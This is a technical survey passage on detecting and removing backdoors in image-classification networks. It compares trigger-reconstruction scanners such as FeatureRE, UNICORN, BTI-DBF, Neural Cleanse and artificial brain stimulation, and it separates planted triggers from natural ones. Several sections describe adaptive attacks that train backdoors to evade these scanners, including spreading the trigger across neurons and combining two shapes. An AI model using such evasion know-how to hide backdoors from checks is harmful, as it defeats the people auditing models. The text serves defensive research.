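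The search adjusts F and m in turn to push the model's output toward the label under test, within three limits. First, F may change the image only slightly, measured by mean squared difference. This allows warps and filters, because the limit depends on how much the colors change and not on how many pixels do. Second, the selected neurons must have nearly the same values for all altered images, a constraint based on the observation about triggered inputs. Third, the mask m may cover at most 5% of the layer, so FeatureRE still looks for something small, but measures size in neurons instead of pixels.

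FeatureRE flags a network if the substituted activations make it assign more than 80% of images to the label. It doesn't compare labels with one another, so it avoids the outlier test's problems with few labels or many infected ones. For the main experiment, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored ones for each of four triggers on CIFAR-10, and gave the defender ten clean images per class. The table shows how many backdoored networks each method found, including TABOR, the improved pixel search by Guo and colleagues.

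| Trigger | FeatureRE | Artificial brain stimulation | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Warping | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Input-aware | 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Clean networks flagged | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

TABOR flagged as many clean networks as warped ones, so it did no better than chance on warping. FeatureRE's advantage on the last three triggers is too large to be luck. Its false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one alarm among 20 networks is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 25%. In smaller tests, it detected a warping backdoor in nine of ten handwritten-digit networks and eight of ten traffic-sign networks. It also detected nine of ten networks in which each class had a different target label, so that the trigger did not send all images to a single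 label.

FeatureRE repairs a network by reversing the sign of the activations in the mask. On average, this reduced attack success from 96.76% to 0.26% and barely affected clean accuracy.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which penalizes the network during training if the trigger-related neurons work independently of the others. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. The researchers take these drops as a sign that a good backdoor needs the separation FeatureRE looks for. One attack is weak evidence for that, because a better-designed one might cause smaller drops.

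### UNICORN: searching for the right description of an image

A change that looks large in one description of an image can be small in another. A faint ripple across a photograph alters nearly every pixel. If the image is instead written as a sum of waves, the ripple alters only a few numbers. UNICORN extends the search to the description itself. It looks for triggers of the form

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t),

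where φ rewrites the image in another form and φ⁻¹ turns it back into pixels. For an ordinary patch, φ changes nothing and the formula is the one in Neural Cleanse. The defender doesn't know which φ suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN trains two networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹, and requires that an image passed through both come back almost unchanged.

UNICORN limits the mask to 10% of the new description, but a flexible enough φ could fit almost any change into a tenth of the numbers. The size limit alone therefore rules out little, so UNICORN relies mostly on two further conditions. The altered image must score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity. The trigger's effect must also transfer to a different clean image. When UNICORN replaces at most 10% of that image's activations with those from the altered image, the network must still choose the target label.

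Removing the transplant condition cut the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%. Dropping a condition can't rule out any solutions, so the condition probably helps by steering the search away from poor ones. But it isn't enough by itself. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, detection accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 55.0%.

UNICORN flags a network if a reconstructed trigger works on more than 90% of images. In tests with 20 backdoored networks per trigger type, it detected 19 with patches, 20 with a photo filter and 18 with warping. Neural Cleanse detected 19 with patches, 2 with the filter and 8 with warping. Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

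Its reconstructed triggers often differed from the real ones but still worked. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research program, suggests a possible reason: the output of backdoored models often changes slowly around triggered inputs, so a search that follows gradients doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

### BTI-DBF: separating out the ordinary features first

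FeatureRE and UNICORN still run a search for every label. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reversed the order of work. A defender knows nothing about the trigger but does have clean images, so their method, BTI-DBF, starts by finding the features that the network needs for clean images. With a for the activations, B for the rest of the network and y for the correct label, it chooses the mask m that minimizes

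ℓ(y, B(m · a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a)).

The first term rewards a mask whose selected features are enough for the right answer, and the second rewards a mask whose remaining features give a wrong answer. BTI-DBF then trains an image-altering network to change the remaining features as much as possible and the selected ones as little as possible, while staying close to the original image. Neither step uses a target label, which the defender learns at the end by seeing how the classifier labels the altered images.

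The method therefore needs only one run instead of one per label. On CIFAR-10 it took about 60 seconds, more than 20 times faster than UNICORN, and the time saved grows with the number of labels. Xu, Huang and colleagues also tested how often each method identified the target label, using ten backdoored networks per trigger and five runs on each network, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

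| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch, planted without changing labels | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warping | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Fewer color shades | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE's 18% on warping seems inconsistent with its designers' own tests, in which it detected 18 of 20 networks. Part of the explanation may be that FeatureRE's detection relies on substituted activations, whereas Xu, Huang and colleagues fed the altered images to the network and recorded its output. FeatureRE can find the right neurons without learning to generate an image that activates them. The repair results in the same study fit this explanation, since FeatureRE reduced the success rate of the warping backdoor to 0.02%. But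 it left the patch backdoor at 35.42% and the color-shade backdoor at 100%, so its average of 0.26% does not carry over to other attacks.

BTI-DBF's own repair, which retrains the network on altered images with their correct labels, brought attack success below 10% in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. It also remained effective against two adaptive attacks. But all the networks in these experiments had backdoors. The method also picks a target label when the network is clean, so a defender can't use its high rate of correct target labels to decide when to trust the result.

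*BAN* (2024) found that the search in the first step can move toward selecting every feature, because nothing limits the size of the mask. If it selects them all, the image-altering network in the second step has no features left to change. Xu, Huang and colleagues had presented the lack of a fixed mask size as an advantage, because the method could set the share of ordinary features automatically. *BAN* replaces the first step with its own.

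*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies trigger reconstruction to models that generate images, and uses the recovered triggers both to detect backdoors and to strengthen them. *REFINE* (2025) argues that defenses that reconstruct the trigger to clean incoming images have intrinsic limitations, and does not use reconstruction.

### Triggers that nobody planted

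All these searches can also find a trigger in a clean network. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph. A face-recognition network may learn the glasses instead of the face and identify anyone wearing them as that person. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, describe a traffic-sign classifier that labels any sign against a rural background as "animal crossing."

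Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers. They built detectors for several families of trigger, including patches, faint changes to the whole image and changes of style, and accepted only triggers no larger than those attackers had used. They found 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model, while Neural Cleanse found 24 in the same models.

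A small trigger that works on nearly every image does not prove that a network was attacked. In one ordinary photograph classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single label. A patch that an attacker had planted in a comparable network was larger, covering 4.6% of the picture.

Some kinds of natural trigger work much less well than others, though. For each of 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, Tao and colleagues recorded the most successful natural trigger of each kind. The average success rate was 88% for patches, 68% for filters and only 32% for warping. They conclude that the warping attack has no natural counterpart, because such distortions don't occur in real photographs. A warp that works on nearly every image would therefore be better evidence of tampering than a patch that does. But this helps only if the search is confined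 to warps, and the image-altering networks in FeatureRE and UNICORN can produce many other changes, including natural triggers.

Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers on three networks and tested them on networks with different architectures that were trained on the same images. Most worked more than 70% of the time.

Surprisingly, then, FeatureRE and UNICORN each flagged only one clean network in 20. Both place conditions on the network's internal activations, which may exclude many natural triggers. FeatureRE also has a final step meant to separate planted triggers from universal adversarial patterns. Differences in the permitted trigger size may also contribute. Nobody has shown that the low rate would hold for a varied collection of downloaded models like the one Tao and colleagues examined.

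### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, measured how quickly false alarms grow as a search widens. They used models from the TrojAI program's detection contest, which were trained to recognize artificial traffic signs in street scenes. In one round, the planted patches covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a detector had to allow triggers as large as 3,200 pixels to find the largest. With that limit, artificial brain stimulation flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

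Many of these alarms had an understandable cause. One clean network had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the center, and the detector found a trigger that looked like that symbol. In a clean general-purpose image classifier, a patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco made the classifier label 78% of hummingbird images as juncos.

EX-RAY compares such a trigger with the ordinary difference between the two classes. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos, so that swapping their values between a hummingbird image and a junco image also swaps the network's answers. It then finds the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch works by adding junco features, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. A purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into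 another would mostly involve different neurons.

The table shows the results of using EX-RAY to check the triggers that artificial brain stimulation had found in two rounds of the contest. Each cell gives the number of backdoored networks detected, then the number of clean networks flagged.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored / clean networks | Without EX-RAY | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches | 276 / 552 | 254 / 218 | 198 / 19 |
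| Round 2, filters | 276 / 552 | 260 / 293 | 204 / 32 |
| Round 3, patches | 252 / 504 | 235 / 208 | 200 / 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 252 / 504 | 213 / 334 | 149 / 39 |

For patches in round 2, the check removed 91% of the false alarms but also discarded 22% of the backdoors already found. The share of flagged networks that had a backdoor rose from 54% to 91%. That share depends on how common backdoors are, and here a third of the networks had one. If only one downloaded network in a hundred were backdoored, about five out of six alarms would be false at the same error rates. By design, the comparison also misses triggers that an attacker builds from the target class's own features, since these look natural.

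Researchers disagree about how much the distinction between planted and natural backdoors matters. Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that users should reject a network with a planted backdoor but can accept natural ones, which are not the developer's fault and are unavoidable when classes resemble each other. Tao and colleagues consider both equally dangerous, because an attacker who finds a natural trigger can use it just as well. The trigger's origin matters to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier, but not to someone who only wants a network that is hard to fool.

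Even for the second purpose, the defender has to know which kinds of trigger to guard against. Tao and colleagues retrained a clean network to resist patches, which lowered the success of the best patch from 95% to 27% and clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. The best filter still worked on 36% of images, down from 48%. When they retrained against style changes instead, the best filter's success fell to zero, but the best patch's success was still 82%.

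## Artificial brain stimulation: testing one neuron at a time

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every label because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. Artificial brain stimulation instead tests the network's neurons one by one, picks the few that seem most able to force a label, and reconstructs triggers only for those. Liu, Lee and colleagues named it after electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique for studying what parts of a brain do by applying a current to them.

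"ABS: Scanning Neural Networks for Back-doors by Artificial Brain Stimulation" assumes that the attacker controls the training and gives each target label one trigger, which works on images of every class. Training then teaches the network to treat the trigger as a very strong sign of the target label. The paper expects one neuron, or a few, to represent this sign, and calls such neurons compromised. In its illustration, a compromised neuron has a value of 20 on an ordinary image and 70 when the trigger is present. At 70, the network predicts the target label whatever values the other neurons have.

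If that is right, a defender can start from any image and vary the neuron's value until it forces the label. This is why the method needs only one clean image per label.

### The response to one neuron

The defender runs the network on a clean image and records the activation of every neuron. To test one neuron, the defender varies its activation x, holds the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values, and runs the later layers to get a curve of each label's score against x.

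These curves consist of straight pieces in most image networks. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not, a rule known as ReLU. Suppose the neuron under test feeds two neurons in the next layer, with outputs

g = max(0, x − 2) and h = max(0, x − 5),

where the constants include the contributions of the neurons held fixed. A neuron one layer further on computes

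s = max(0, 3g − 6h − 3),

and the target label's score rises and falls with s. Up to x = 2, both g and h are 0, and so is s. Between 2 and 5 only g is active, and the sum inside s is 3x − 9, so s stays at 0 until x = 3 and then climbs to 6 at x = 5. Beyond 5 the sum is 21 − 3x, so s falls back to 0 at x = 7 and stays there. A clean image on which x is 1 gives no hint of the peak, but varying x reveals it.

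Each neuron in a later layer can add a bend to every straight piece it receives, so with N neurons per layer and d layers, the number of pieces in the exact curve can grow like N to the power d. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) proved in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that, for a ReLU network with one varying input and at least three neurons per layer, the maximum attainable number of pieces is exactly the product of the layer sizes after one is added to each. Three layers of 512 neurons could therefore produce 513³ pieces, or about 135 million.

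Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, when the weights are random, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In small digit classifiers, they found that the number stayed close to the neuron count throughout training. For the three layers above, this would mean roughly 1,500 pieces. These results don't cover weights that an attacker sets by hand.

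Exact analysis is practical for a single line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found every piece along a line between two inputs, often within seconds, for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. But brain stimulation needs curves for every neuron and every image. At one second per neuron, a million neurons would take more than eleven days for one image. Liu, Lee and colleagues' exact version took hours on a complex network, and they switched to sampling.

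Sampling can miss what a network does between the sampled points. In a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch of situations, skipped by an evenly spaced sample, in which the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong one. In the example above, samples at x = 3, 7 and 11 all give 0 and miss the peak.

To reduce this risk, the method of Liu, Lee and colleagues takes more samples between any three neighboring samples that don't lie close to a straight line. It also samples the curves of different labels at slightly different values of x. All the labels' scores depend on the same earlier neurons, so their curves tend to bend in the same places. When a bend shows up for one label, the method samples the others more closely there too. The sampling starts at the recorded activation and moves outward in both directions. On the upper side, it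 stops once the curves have stayed straight over longer and longer intervals. A peak could still lie further out, so the method isn't guaranteed to find every peak.

### From suspicious neurons to triggers

For each image and label, the method subtracts the label's actual score on that image from the highest point of the curve. The neuron's effect on the label is the smallest of these differences across all images that don't already belong to the label. The method then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest effects on a label.

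Suppose the defender has images of a cat, a ship and a frog. One neuron can raise the airplane score by 9, 8 and 10, but it raises the truck score by 8, 7 and 9. Its smallest rise is 8 for airplane and 7 for truck, which leaves a gap of 1. A second neuron raises the airplane score by 12, 11 and 0.5 and has no effect on other labels, so its gap is 0.5. A third raises the airplane score by 6, 7 and 6 and no other label by more than 1. Its gap is at least 5, so it ranks first even though the other two have higher peaks.

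The ranking follows from the assumed attack. The trigger has to work on every image, so a large effect on some images and a tiny one on others suggests that the neuron represents an ordinary feature. A neuron that raises the scores of several labels probably represents something they share.

The method keeps the ten highest-ranked neurons as candidates. A high peak does not prove that there is a backdoor, because it may be that no image can bring the neuron to that level. In a backdoored digit classifier, Liu, Lee and colleagues found an ordinary neuron whose curves looked much like those of a compromised one. Across all their images, including those with the trigger, the ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, a level at which its curve showed no rise. The compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4 when the trigger was present.

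The method therefore tries to build a trigger for each candidate. It uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but minimizes a different quantity:

w₁ · D − w₂ · a + w₃ · |m|.

Here a is the candidate's activation on the stamped image, D is the change in the other neurons of its layer, |m| is the size of the mask, and the w's are fixed weights. The method adds a heavy penalty if the mask exceeds a set limit, 6% of the image in most tests. To look for photo filters, it replaces the mask with a formula that computes each new pixel from the old one and the largest, smallest and average values around it.

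This formula does not include the target label. The search only tries to recreate the conditions of the stimulation experiment, with one neuron very active and its neighbors unchanged. If it succeeds, the network should then output the target label. For an ordinary neuron the search usually fails, because whatever excites that neuron in an image also excites others. The method uses 30% of the available images to build the trigger and the rest to measure how often the trigger produces the label. The network's score is the highest success rate among the candidates.

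Liu, Lee and colleagues later changed the search for the TrojAI detection contest. According to Liu's code page, the contest version also rewards a higher score for the target label, which makes it more like Neural Cleanse.

### Results with one image per label

The 2019 tests covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks across seven architectures and six datasets. Liu, Lee and colleagues trained 170 of the backdoored networks, using five patches, two faint patterns and two photo filters as triggers. They took the other seven from earlier studies, including *Neural Cleanse* and *BadNets*. The method received one clean image per label.

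All the backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs scored between 90% and 100%. The lowest score for any backdoored network in the study was 77%, for a bomb-shaped trigger in a network that locates traffic signs in street scenes. The clean version of that network scored 5%.

For clean networks, the paper reports the highest score among 20 networks of each architecture. These maximums ranged from 33% to 65% on traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 they were 60% for two architectures and 80% for the other two. With one image per label, the CIFAR-10 test uses only ten images, so a clean network at 80% and a backdoored one at 90% differ by about one image.

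A single threshold also can't separate all the backdoored networks from the clean ones, since the bomb trigger's score of 77% is below the highest clean score on CIFAR-10. Liu, Lee and colleagues proposed comparing each candidate with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same network and raising an alarm if the candidate's score is an outlier. But they published the raw scores and not the decisions, so the study doesn't show how many of the 321 networks the full procedure would have classified correctly.

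The clean networks that scored 80% had natural triggers, which looked like deer antlers when reconstructed and made the networks label other images as deer. Most of the deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some networks learned to rely on antlers so heavily that they outweighed the rest of the image. In one architecture, two of the 20 clean networks reached 80%, while most scored below 65%.

A natural feature such as antlers is more likely to pass the test when it has to fool only one class. Liu, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers, each of which made the network classify images of one class as the next. For these triggers, the method needed five additional images per label. It found nine of the ten with a score of 100%, but a clean network also scored 100% for the label "deer" because of the antlers.

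Liu, Lee and colleagues also tried the method without any real images on 23 backdoored networks of one architecture, using the networks themselves to generate an artificial image for each label. Twenty of the 23 networks still scored at least 80%, but they considered the test too small to show that the method works without data.

### Thirty public models

Liu, Lee and colleagues then scanned 30 face-analysis networks from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Fifteen of the networks estimated age using eight labels, and the other fifteen classified gender using two. The researchers built each trigger from one image per label but tested it on 1,000 images, so these scores are much more precise than those for CIFAR-10.

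One age network stood out because a patch made it assign 88.1% of the images to the group aged 25 to 32, while the other fourteen scored between 11% and 57%. Its ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, a little below the others' average of 75.3%. The highest score among the gender networks was 85.9%, for a patch that made the network classify faces as female, but others scored as high as 83%. Such weaknesses seem to be common in networks with only two labels.

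Liu, Lee and colleagues called the age network suspicious, or at least faulty. They could not determine whether someone had tampered with it, and a bias in its training data could produce the same result. A real defender would face the same uncertainty, and would have even less evidence without fourteen similar networks for comparison.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Liu, Lee and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same networks, once with a single image per label and once with the full training set. Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image. In the table, "patterns" includes patches and faint patterns. The filter results for Neural Cleanse come from the run with the full training set.

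| Network | Stimulation, patterns | Neural Cleanse, patterns, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, patterns, full training set | Stimulation, filters | Neural Cleanse, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers | 98% | 22% | 67% | 98% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 19 layers | 98% | 27% | 60% | 97% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 100% | 7% | 73% | 98% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 100% | 7% | 73% | 98% | 17% |
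| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 100% | 22% | 78% | 99% | 22% |
| Traffic signs, 19 layers | 99% | 22% | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| Traffic signs, 110 layers | 98% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 33% |

The figures that the paper presents as detection rates measure different things for the two methods. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored networks in which the flagged labels included the true target, averaged over five runs. The brain stimulation figures are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers. If three backdoored networks scored 100%, 100% and 90%, the table would show 97%, but the method would detect all three with an alarm threshold of 88% and only two with a threshold of 95%.

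The average also leaves out false alarms. By the same measure, the clean networks with the antler triggers would score 80%. Neural Cleanse, at its usual settings and with one image per label, correctly cleared 85% to 100% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, depending on the architecture. The paper gives no corresponding figure for brain stimulation. Brain stimulation probably detected more backdoors here, since its scores for backdoored networks were consistently high, but we can't tell from the table how many more.

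Trigger size also matters. On the 19-layer CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none of the larger ones. Most of the comparison therefore used triggers of about the size at which Neural Cleanse began to fail. This limit was far below the 19% that Wang and colleagues found on their traffic-sign network, perhaps because that network was shallower.

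Brain stimulation also has a size limit, which the defender sets. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, lists independence from trigger size among the method's advantages, but in the original tests this held only if the mask was allowed to be at least as large as the trigger. For a trigger covering 25% of the image, the score was 40% with the usual 6% limit and 100% with a 25% limit. Raising the limit also lets in more natural triggers, as it did in the TrojAI contest.

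The speed advantage is clearer. For the 110-layer traffic-sign network, brain stimulation took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours. For a face-recognition network with 2,622 labels, brain stimulation took about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. Testing the neurons takes time, but the method then builds only ten triggers, however many labels there are.

### Three attacks on the method by its designers

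Liu, Lee and colleagues also trained backdoored networks to evade their own method. Each of their three adaptive attacks added a penalty during training to discourage neurons that stand out. One penalized differences in activity among the neurons of a layer. Another penalized the average difference in activity between clean and triggered images, and the last penalized the largest such difference.

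They applied these penalties at various strengths to three CIFAR-10 architectures. They stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points or, in some cases, when the penalty was already close to zero. The triggers still worked on every test image. Brain stimulation detected all of these networks when it checked 40 candidates instead of 10.

This is better evidence than most detection papers of the time offered, but it has gaps. Checking 40 candidates gives a clean network four times as many chances to produce something like the antlers, and the paper doesn't report how clean networks score under this setting. Also, the penalties acted on the neurons' activity during training, and none targeted the quantity the method ranks, which is how far a label's score rises when only one neuron changes. Liu, Lee and colleagues thought more sophisticated attacks were possible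 and left them to later work.

### Later tests of the method

Testing only the highest-ranked neurons can miss a compromised one. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a backdoored network from the first TrojAI round whose compromised neuron ranked 134th, so testing the top ten or the top 40 candidates would have missed it.

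They also ran brain stimulation, with ten candidates, on the public training networks from the first four rounds, leaving out those with filter triggers. It classified 67%, 62%, 71% and 79% of the networks correctly, respectively. But a detector that called every network clean would have been right 67% of the time in the second and third rounds, which had two clean networks for every one with a patch backdoor, according to counts by Liu, Shen and colleagues.

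A fairer measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.70 in the first round and between 0.55 and 0.57 in the other three. Brain stimulation made no mistakes on 20 networks that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. However, Shen and colleagues had planted backdoors in seven of these networks with Liu, Ma and colleagues' method of exciting chosen neurons, which suits a search for single neurons particularly well.

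Shen and colleagues' own method starts a trigger search for every plausible label instead of making an early shortlist. It then keeps giving more time to the searches that look most promising, but occasionally picks one at random so that searches that progress slowly at first still have a chance to succeed. Combined with a check for natural triggers, the method classified 89% to 91% of the contest networks correctly.

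Qiu and colleagues found a more basic problem when they reran the original code. As triggers, they used the same small patches as in their test of Neural Cleanse, in two architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Brain stimulation could detect the backdoor when half of the training images carried the trigger. When only 11% or 1.5% did, the scores stayed below the code's alarm threshold of 88% and were close to those of clean networks, even though the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time.

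This is hard to reconcile with the original results, which included networks trained on data with 1%, 9% and 50% poisoned images. Liu, Lee and colleagues reported one score for all three rates, and Qiu and colleagues could reproduce it only at the highest rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of poisoned images changes each neuron less, so the backdoor is spread over many neurons. They didn't test this by stimulating groups of neurons, and a poor ranking or a failed trigger search could also explain the failure at lower rates.

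A second experiment fits their explanation better. Qiu and colleagues poisoned half the images but kept every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean network, so no single neuron could change much. In the 16-layer CIFAR-10 network, the backdoored version scored 56% and the clean one 58%, even though the trigger worked on 99.8% of images.

Artificial brain stimulation also did poorly in more recent comparisons. In tests by *BadBone* (2026), which attacks image models that users adapt to new tasks, it detected none of the six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and neither did Neural Cleanse. Both methods assume a fixed target label, which some of those backdoors lacked. *DeBackdoor*, which has no access to a network's neurons, outperformed brain stimulation on most of the backdoors in its tests.

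### When one neuron is not enough

In the original tests, the method found an average of two to eight compromised neurons per network, depending on the dataset and architecture. Any one of them was enough to reconstruct a working trigger, so the defender only had to find one. Detection is harder when the backdoor needs several neurons to act together.

Suppose two neurons, a and b, output 0 on clean images and 1 when the trigger is present. If they add 3a + 3b to the target label's score, the trigger raises the score by 6, and so does stimulating a alone to 2. The curve reveals the backdoor, but the trigger search may still fail if no small patch can raise a to 2 while b stays at 0.

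If the score instead rises by 6 times the smaller of a and b, the trigger has the same effect, but stimulating a alone does nothing at any level, because b is still 0. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, since for any two numbers

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested a backdoor of this general kind. Their CIFAR-10 network gave the target label only if the picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The trigger worked on 99.9% of images, and brain stimulation did not detect the backdoor. They could run the method on only this one of their backdoored networks, because the released program supported just one dataset and one architecture.

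Splitting a trigger into several pieces isn't enough to defeat the method. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* predicted that a spread-out trigger would easily bypass it, but one of the patches in the original tests consisted of separate pieces, and the networks trained with it scored 100%. Veldanda and Garg's trigger probably evaded the method because neither of its shapes worked alone, so the network had to combine two signals, but they didn't examine the neurons to confirm this.

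Liu, Lee and colleagues suggested extending the method to groups of neurons. In 15 backdoored networks, they reconstructed triggers from all the compromised neurons at once, and the results looked no better than those from a single neuron. But they had already found each of those neurons individually, so the experiment doesn't show how to find a group whose members have no effect on their own.

Testing every group of neurons becomes impractical as the groups get larger. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and 22,238,720 triples. Each larger group also has more settings to test, because the defender has to vary its neurons independently. With 20 activation levels per neuron, one image requires 10,240 runs through the later layers for single neurons, about 52 million for pairs and 178 billion for triples. If the single neurons took one minute, the pairs would take three and a half days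 and the triples 33 years. Later attacks spread the trigger's effect over far more than three neurons.

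## Pruning channels by their Lipschitz bound

Searching for groups of neurons is slow because the network has to run again for every group and every activation level. Zheng and colleagues' method doesn't run the network. It uses the weights to compute an upper bound on how fast each channel's output can change as the image changes. It prunes channels whose bounds are unusually high for their layer, without first determining whether the network has a backdoor. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 4,800 channels, so the method requires about 4,800 small calculations.

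### A bound for one channel

Before ReLU, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and adds constants. For two inputs z and z′, subtracting one output from the other cancels the constants and leaves W(z − z′). The layer can therefore stretch the distance between the inputs by at most

σ(W) = the largest value of ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖ over all z other than 0,

which is the spectral norm of W. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and it adds nothing to the bound.

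If two images are a distance d apart, their outputs are at most σ(W₁) · d apart after the first layer, σ(W₂) · σ(W₁) · d after the second, and so on. Channel k in layer l receives the output of layer l − 1 and applies its own weights, wₖ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

σ(wₖ) · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁).

This product is the channel Lipschitz bound. All channels in a layer receive the same input, so every factor except the first, the channel's own norm σ(wₖ), is the same for all of them. The method therefore only has to compute σ(wₖ) to compare channels within a layer, although a guarantee about the whole network would need the full product. Shortcuts that skip layers, as in ResNet-18, change the formula for the common factor, but it still cancels when channels are compared.

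The channels' bounds share a common factor, but their true Lipschitz constants don't. Suppose the first layer has two neurons, a = max(0, 3x₁) and b = max(0, x₂), so σ(W₁) = 3. In the second layer, channel A computes 2b and channel B computes a. Their own norms are 2 and 1, so their bounds are 6 and 3, and A appears twice as sensitive as B. But A changes at most twice as fast as the image, and B up to three times as fast. The bound assumes that every channel receives its signal along the direction that the earlier layers amplify most, which isn't true of A. A channel that detects the trigger can therefore look ordinary in its own layer if its sensitivity comes from earlier layers, although the channels that feed it may stand out in theirs.

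### Convolutions and batch normalization

A 3×3 filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights. Written as a matrix that acts on entire 32×32 feature maps, it has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns. Zheng and colleagues considered this matrix too slow to compute and too large to store, so they arranged the weights in a 64×9 matrix and used its spectral norm to approximate that of the larger one.

With this approximation, the number is no longer an upper bound. The true norm of a three-by-three filter is between one and three times the norm of the table. For example, consider two filters with a single input channel, one with a weight of 3 in the center and zeros elsewhere, and the other with nine weights of 1. Both get a norm of 3. But if the whole image becomes slightly brighter, the first filter's output rises by three times that amount and the second's by nine times, except at the edges. The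 approximation can therefore underestimate the norm of filters that respond to broad, faint patterns relative to those that respond to a small spot.

Most modern image networks also apply batch normalization after each convolution, which brings every channel to a standard range. Once training is over, it turns a channel's raw output z into

γ · (z − c) / s + β,

where c and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation as recorded during training, and γ and β are learned numbers. This is one more linear step, so Zheng and colleagues merge it with the convolution, which multiplies the channel's norm by |γ| / s. A filter of norm 2 with γ = 1.5 and s = 0.5 then counts as 6, while a filter of norm 8 with γ = 1 and s = 4 counts as only 2.

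Merging batch normalization into the convolution may help expose channels that detect the trigger. If a channel outputs 1 on the 10% of training images that carry the trigger and 0 on all others, its standard deviation is 0.3. If only 1% carry the trigger, it is about 0.1. Dividing the channel's weights by such a small number raises their norm. However, training also sets the scale factor γ, which could offset this increase. Zheng and colleagues didn't examine whether it does.

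### The pruning rule

For each layer, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the channels' norms. It prunes channel k if

σ(wₖ) > mean + u · standard deviation.

The threshold u is the method's only setting. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the norms in a layer have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the method prunes channels above 1.6 when u = 3 and above 2.0 when u = 5.

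The rule can remove channels from clean networks too. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 0.13%, or six or seven channels in ResNet-18, would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. Removing so few would probably do little harm, but all the networks in the paper's results had backdoors, so the effect on a clean network is unknown.

### Trigger-activated change

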